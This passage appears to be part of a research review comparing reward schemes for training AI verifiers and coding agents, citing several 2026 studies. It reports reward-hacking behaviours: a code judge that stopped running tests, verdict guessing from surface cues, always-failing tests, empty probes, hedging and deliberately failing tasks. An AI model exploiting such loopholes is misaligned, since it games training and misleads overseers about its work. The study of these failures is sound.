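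The finished model seems able to assess its own proofs. Shao and colleagues ran it 32 times on each of 31 problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proofs it rated highest were much better than average. Its proofs also improved when it could revise them up to seven times based on its own analysis. The same verifier judged both results. Human experts graded its proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition, where it scored 118 out of 120, but that result relied on a very large search, starting from 64 proofs per problem with 64 analyses of each.

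These experiments don't separate the effect of the self-assessment reward from the rest of the training. They are closer to coding than RLCR is, because the model can use what it finds to repair its work, and re-reading a proof is much like re-reading a file. But the model can't run a proof to see whether it fails, as it could with code.

### Training on the verdict alone

Rewarding only the final verdict can sometimes improve checking, even when nothing judges the reasoning. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge solutions written by others. The model thinks through a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and judges whether the whole solution is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if that final verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it labeled the steps.

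They then tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or say that there isn't one. After training on only 3,200 solutions, a small instruction-following model raised its score from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100. A version built for longer reasoning went from 60.3 to 85.2. So rewarding the models only for the verdict also taught them to locate errors.

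When Fan and colleagues had the instruction-following model write out its reasoning, its score rose by 13.9 points, but it rose by only 0.7 points when the model gave its labels and verdict directly.

They use information theory to explain when this should work. Let R be what the model knows before it reasons, Z its reasoning, Y the true labels of the steps and D the true verdict. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

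The left side is how much information the reasoning contains about the steps. On the right, the first term is how uncertain the verdict is before the model reasons, the second depends on how often its final verdict is wrong, and the last is how uncertain the verdict would remain if the labels were known. Suppose the two possible verdicts start out equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model's final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47. If knowing the labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.10 = 0.43 bits about the steps. But if the model could already guess the verdict with 90% accuracy from how the solution looks, the right side would be negative, and the inequality would hold even if the reasoning contained no information about the steps.

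Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears to have found such a shortcut. It quickly became better at the verdict, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. A version that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. A coding agent might learn that long patches, or patches for certain kinds of bugs, usually fail, and make accurate claims without testing anything.

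The gains were also much smaller on records of agents at work. Fan and colleagues measured how often three models found the first mistake in records from four kinds of task, including web research and customer service. The models' average accuracy started just above 40% and rose by 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points. In one case, on questions from HotpotQA, accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Fan and colleagues point out that agents often fail because they left something out or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no single wrong step to find. Failures to check are often like this, since a missing test leaves no visible mistake in the record.

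The models in this study also judged fixed records of someone else's work, so they could neither run a test to settle a doubt nor fail the task on purpose.

### Using wrong predictions without rewarding right ones

In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask the model whether its action will succeed, after it acts but before it learns the result. If the prediction is wrong, they give the attempt more weight in training by multiplying its loss by 1 + α, where α is usually 1. The prediction itself earns no reward, so this isn't a reward for accurate claims, but it tests whether giving more weight to attempts the model predicted wrongly improves its later predictions.

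The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and on single tool calls. The table shows the share of predicted successes late in training that were actually failures.

| Attempts with extra weight | Science questions | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Random attempts | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 25.0% | 39.3% |
| Wrong predictions, α = 1 | 23.9% | 33.6% |

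With α = 0.5, the rate on science questions fell further, to 20.9%, while task accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Giving extra weight to every failure worked nearly as well on science questions, so much of the gain there didn't depend on the predictions. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which had already cut the rate from about 75% to 34.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent that helps a simulated user over several turns. With ordinary reinforcement learning, 5.3% of its predicted successes were failures. This fell to 3.1% with α = 1 and to 2.5% with α = 2. But at α = 2, the model had moved towards predicting failure almost every time. An agent that rarely predicts success will rarely be wrong when it does, so excessive hedging can improve this measure. Overall, its predictions were more accurate at α = 1 (87.8%) than at α = 2 (84.0%).

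Of the agents and models in these experiments, this one comes closest to being able to gather evidence, because it sees how the user responds before it acts again. But it makes each prediction before the response arrives. Zhang and colleagues measured how well it did the task and how well it predicted the results, not whether it checked its work more often.

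## Which reward works better in direct comparisons?

Most of the models in the last section that were rewarded for accurate claims couldn't run anything. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a similar reward to a model that could run tests, and it largely stopped running them.

### A code judge that stopped testing

The model receives a programming-contest problem and someone else's solution, and outputs a verdict on whether the solution is correct. It can write and run its own tests but has no access to the official ones. In a diagnostic run, its reward depended only on whether this verdict was right. Average tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to above 70%. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

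Deng and colleagues blame the training data, in which 85% of the programs were wrong. A model that always rejected would be right 85% of the time, and few tests could justify changing that verdict. The model would already reject a program in which a test finds a bug, and a program that passes is still more likely to be wrong than right unless the test exposes more than 82% of bugs. Weaker tests would still have some value under the Brier score. A test that exposes 60% of bugs and raises no false alarms would reduce the expected loss by about 0.02.

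The solution was to require evidence. Rejecting a wrong program now earns only 0.05. The model also submits a script that generates an input meant to break the program. It earns another 0.05 if the script runs, 0.10 if the input is legal, 0.75 if the program fails on it, and 0.05 for naming the right kind of failure. Accepting a correct program earns 1. *Veri-R1* (2025), a method for checking factual claims, similarly adds a reward for finding the right evidence, to guard against lucky guesses.

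With the new reward, the share of wrong programs that the model could break rose from 40.61% before training to 62.67% after. Its verdict accuracy on a new benchmark of contest programs rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. The verdict-only figures come from a different set of programs, so we can't use the two runs to measure the difference between the rewards.

An input that breaks nothing still earns up to 0.20 on a wrong program, but that is only a fifth of what a real counterexample earns. A bigger problem is that the model can now earn more by accepting a program it believes is probably wrong. Suppose it searches for a bug, finds none and thinks the program has a 31% chance of being right. Accepting the program has an expected reward of 0.31. Rejecting it with a harmless input has an expected reward of 0.69 × 0.20, or about 0.14, if rejecting a correct program earns nothing.

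Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the model accepted a wrong program. By the same calculation, this penalty raises the confidence needed for acceptance from about 17% to 41%. On the harder programs, the share of accepted programs that were right rose from 77.78% to 80.98%, but the share of right programs that the model accepted fell from 76.67% to 62.86%. The team left the penalty out of the final version.

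### A judge that loses reward for checking

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, also train a judge that can gather evidence, but they reduce its reward for doing so. The judge decides whether another agent has completed a task on a computer, such as adding notes to every slide of a presentation. It receives the agent's actions and latest screenshots and lists a few conditions for success. If the screenshots leave some conditions open, it can send a second model, the probe, to inspect the live computer for up to two rounds of 15 steps. The probe stays fixed during training, and the judge earns:

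| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that rewarding only correctness wouldn't teach the judge when to stop checking, because a right verdict would get the same reward with or without a needless check. The judge also gets only one attempt from each state, because the computer may contain unsaved edits or open dialogs that a rerun doesn't reproduce, and probing changes it further. The trainer therefore compares attempts across different states and can't see whether the judge would have done just as well from the same state without checking.

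This is a good reason to reduce the reward for checking, but the single attempt is only part of the problem. Even with many attempts per state, a correctness reward would treat all right verdicts equally. The argument is also untested, because Wang, Lu and colleagues didn't train a judge on correctness alone.

Since a wrong verdict costs less after a probe, the schedule could encourage empty probes. Let p be the judge's chance of being right without the probe and p′ its chance with it. If it always reaches a verdict, its expected reward is:

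- without the probe: 1.7p − 0.7
- with the probe: p′ − 0.3

The probe is worthwhile if p′ is greater than 1.7p − 0.4. An empty probe leaves the judge's chance of being right unchanged (p′ = p), so it is worthwhile only when p is below about 57%. A judge choosing between success and failure can be right at least half the time by picking the more likely one. Empty probes therefore help only when p is between 50% and 57%, and they add at most 0.05 to the expected reward. The judge can use a second round without losing any more reward, but the two-round limit restricts how much it can exploit this.

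The schedule is more likely to discourage useful probes:

| Chance of being right without the probe | Chance needed with the probe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 80% | 96% |
| 90% | impossible |

Above about 82%, even a probe that always revealed the truth wouldn't be worthwhile.

The trained judge showed no sign of excessive probing. While it supplied rewards for another agent's training, it tried to probe in 4.28% of cases, compared with 5.70% for an untrained judge. Its verdicts matched the true outcome in 81.4% of cases, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge. However, it was still wrong in almost a fifth of cases and seldom investigated further.

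The trained judge also seems to have directed its probe better. In 33 cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence, the probe looked for relevant evidence in 61.9% of its actions, compared with 47.6% when an untrained GPT-5.4 directed it. Aimless scrolling and waiting made up 5.5% of its actions, compared with 16.2% under GPT-5.4. Because the two judges are different models, the reward may not explain the whole difference.

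On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.73% to 79.41% after it imitated about 1,270 examples from a stronger model, and then to 82.00% with reinforcement learning. The reward therefore accounts for less than a third of the gain. Without access to the probe, the trained judge's accuracy fell to 74.09%, though some of that drop may come from cases it left undecided. Averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks, training raised the judge's accuracy from 69.58% to 74.08%.

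The better verdicts helped the other agent slightly. With four attempts at each of 280 tasks, it solved 123 before training, 128 after training on the untrained judge's verdicts and 132 after training on the trained judge's. On the 74 tasks that involve several applications, which it hadn't practised, it solved 13, 15 and 17.

### Rewarding what an agent believes or what it does

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates a reward for stating a belief from a reward for acting sensibly on the evidence. In one game, an agent must find a red cylinder under one of four cups. It lifts cup 1 and finds a green cylinder, then lifts cup 3 and finds nothing. Before each action, it writes down which answers it still considers possible, which at this point are cups 2 and 4.

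The simulator knows the rules of the game, so it can compute exactly what the agent should believe. If θ is a possible location, p_0(θ) its starting probability, and a_s and o_s the action and observation at step s, then the probability before step t is

b_t(θ) ∝ p_0(θ) × ∏_{s<t} p(o_s | θ, a_1, …, a_s)

In these games, the same action in the same situation always reveals the same thing, so the simulator rules out every location that conflicts with what the agent has seen. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining locations to add up to one, which gives cups 2 and 4 a probability of one half each.

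The belief term of the reward compares the agent's written belief with these probabilities. The action term does not depend on the written belief. It uses a teacher program that looks ahead from the exact probabilities, and the agent's action earns the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose it. Lifting cup 2 earns about 0, while answering "cup 4" earns −7.42 whether or not the cylinder is there.

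The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It was trained on HiddenGames, which includes the cups game, but not on the visual puzzles in Pro-Worlds or the simulated kitchen tasks in RoboQuest.

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Belief term only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Action term only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
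| Both terms | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Action term only, more data | 36.2% | 28.7% | 61.2% |

The belief term alone left accuracy unchanged on the games the model was trained on and lowered it on the other two benchmarks. The action term accounts for the whole gain. The belief-only run also lacked a rule that filters out bad actions, but the difference is large.

The way the belief term was scored helps explain why it failed. Each turn received only its own score, which depended on whether the written belief fitted the evidence so far. An agent that had lifted no cups could score well by writing that all four were possible, and lifting one wouldn't have improved that turn's score. The experiment shows that rewarding accurate reports of existing evidence doesn't make an agent look for more. With a claim-accuracy reward at the end of a run, however, an agent loses reward if it remains uncertain.

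The belief term made the agent's beliefs more accurate. On HiddenGames, they matched the evidence exactly on 57% of turns with both terms, compared with 39% with the action term alone. But the agent became more likely to act on mistaken beliefs. When it believed only one answer was possible although the evidence still allowed several, it gave that answer 95% of the time with both terms, compared with 44% with the action term alone.

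Sin and colleagues call an answer premature if the most likely answer has a probability below 95% given the evidence, or if a kitchen task still has unmet requirements. Across three models, training with the action term cut the share of premature answers from 76–87% to 44–46%. The trained agents improved because they took more steps before answering. Their answers were no more accurate than before at the same level of evidence.

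Some of those extra steps did little. After the 4-billion-parameter model had named a single cup, 46 of its 48 further lifts were of that same cup. In the cups game and a similar one, the model repeated a wrong answer after the extra step 66% of the time. The reward allows this because an unnecessary step reduces it by only about 0.2, far less than a premature answer does. The trained agents also gave no answer in 19% of HiddenGames episodes, compared with 7% before training.

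Training with the action term gave higher accuracy than training with a judge's process reward in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and averaged 9.3 points higher across all nine. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored the agent's beliefs against the hidden truth, and the agent also earned reward for a right final answer. If the cylinder is under cup 4, such a judge scores "cup 4" above "cup 2 or 4", although the evidence supports only the second belief. With the judge, 56–83% of answers were premature. But the two methods also used different learning algorithms and sampled attempts differently, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

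### Rewarding tests that reject wrong patches

For coding agents that run their own tests, the closest comparison comes from Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. Their agent writes both a patch and a test. The trainer runs the test on deliberately broken versions of the patch and on failed patches from other attempts at the same issue. Let S be this set of wrong patches. The test earns

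(share of S rejected) + 0.5 if it rejects all of S + h

where h is −0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own patch when it is wrong, −0.25 if it rejects the patch when it is right, and 0 otherwise. The first two parts reward the quality of the check, and h penalises a false verdict on the agent's own work. A working patch earns 3, which is enough to rank every attempt with a working patch above every attempt without one.

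They trained the same starting model with different rewards, using the same issues and number of attempts, and tested it on 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Reward | Issues solved | Share of accepted patches that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Outcome reward | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Outcome reward and test score | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with extra credit for useful assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% |

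Adding the test score made the agent's tests much more reliable, but the agent solved only about three more issues. With the full reward, which gives extra credit to the assertions that caught wrong patches, it solved about nine more than with outcome reward alone. These gains depended on the broken versions. When Mohsin and colleagues removed them, the agent solved 38.1% of the issues, slightly fewer than with outcome reward alone.

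Training on outcome reward alone, which includes no reward for testing, also made the model's tests somewhat better. On a fixed set of patches, the starting model's tests rejected 73% of the wrong ones, compared with 78% after training on outcome reward and 87.4% after training on the full reward.

The test score has a loophole. A test that always fails rejects every wrong patch, so it earns 1.5 if the agent's own patch is wrong and 1.25 if it is right. The trained agent didn't exploit this, since its tests accepted 80% of right patches, up from 72%. The median number of assertions per test also rose from 0 to 11. But its tests rejected 91% of patches broken in ways it had seen in training and only 74% of wrong patches written by other systems, so some of what it learned was specific to the kinds of mistakes in its training.

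This is good evidence for rewarding tests that can fail. It doesn't show whether rewarding accurate claims alone would have been enough, because the test score combines both.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained the same test-running coding agent once with a reward for checking and once with a reward for an accurate final claim. A useful experiment would compare five rewards:

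- outcome reward alone
- outcome reward and a fixed verification bonus
- outcome reward and a Brier score for the final claim
- outcome reward with both the bonus and the Brier score
- outcome reward and a score for tests that reject wrong patches

Every version of the agent should start from the same model, train on the same tasks and end by stating the chance that its patch works. The trainer should subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a small bonus stays small. The tasks should include enough easy and hard ones that the agent can't predict whether its patch works without checking it.

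Three measurements matter most. The first is the share of patches that pass the hidden tests. The second is the Brier loss of the agent's final claims, compared with the loss from always stating its average pass rate. The third is the share of the agent's checks that can fail, which the trainer can measure by running the agent's tests on correct and incorrect patches. Evaluating each agent with test-running disabled would also help. If its claims stay just as accurate, it wasn't basing them on its tests.

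The experiment would have to be large. With 500 issues and one attempt at each, the difference between two agents that solve about 60% has a standard error of roughly three percentage points, if their results are independent. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,100 issues, or repeated attempts at fewer issues. Each reward would also need several training runs, since in Sin and colleagues' work accuracy varied by up to four points between similar runs.

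The bonus would look better if it led to a higher pass rate than outcome reward alone and the added checks were ones that could fail. The case against it would be stronger if the agent ran more checks but produced no more passing patches, and a smaller share of the checks could fail. The claim-accuracy reward would look better if the agent ran more real checks without being rewarded for them, made more accurate claims and solved at least as many issues. If only its claims improved, it might just have learned to state lower confidence. If combining the two rewards worked best, the bonus might be helping the agent discover checks that the claim reward then makes worthwhile.

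### The rewards compared

| Reward | What the trainer must observe | Exploit that remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | finished work and hidden tests | lucky, unchecked patches | raised issues solved from 35.2% to 39.6% and improved tests slightly for Mohsin and colleagues |
| Verification bonus | which actions the agent took | empty or endless checks | a student controller with several such bonuses ended up solving nothing; no isolated test on a full coding agent |
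| Bonus only on success | actions and outcome | empty checks on tasks the agent would pass anyway | image models used their tool every time, with little gain in accuracy |
| Rubric credit | full record and a reliable judge | checks that only look rigorous | Orchard's solve rate was within a point of outcome reward, without a matched comparison |
| Score for rejecting wrong patches | the agent's tests, wrong patches and their true results | tests fitted to familiar mistakes, or tests that always fail | share of accepted patches that were right rose from 28.5% to 38.4% in a matched comparison |
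| Claim-accuracy reward | final claim and true result | guessing from the base rate; failing on purpose if success earns too little | tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one for Deng and colleagues; confidence became more accurate in models without tools |
| Claim-accuracy reward, reduced for checking | claim, true result and whether the agent checked | skipping useful checks | accuracy rose from 79.41% to 82.00% for Wang, Lu and colleagues, with no test of correctness alone |
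| Action scored against exact beliefs | every observation and the rules of the task | cheap, redundant steps | premature answers fell from 76–87% to 44–46% for Sin and colleagues |
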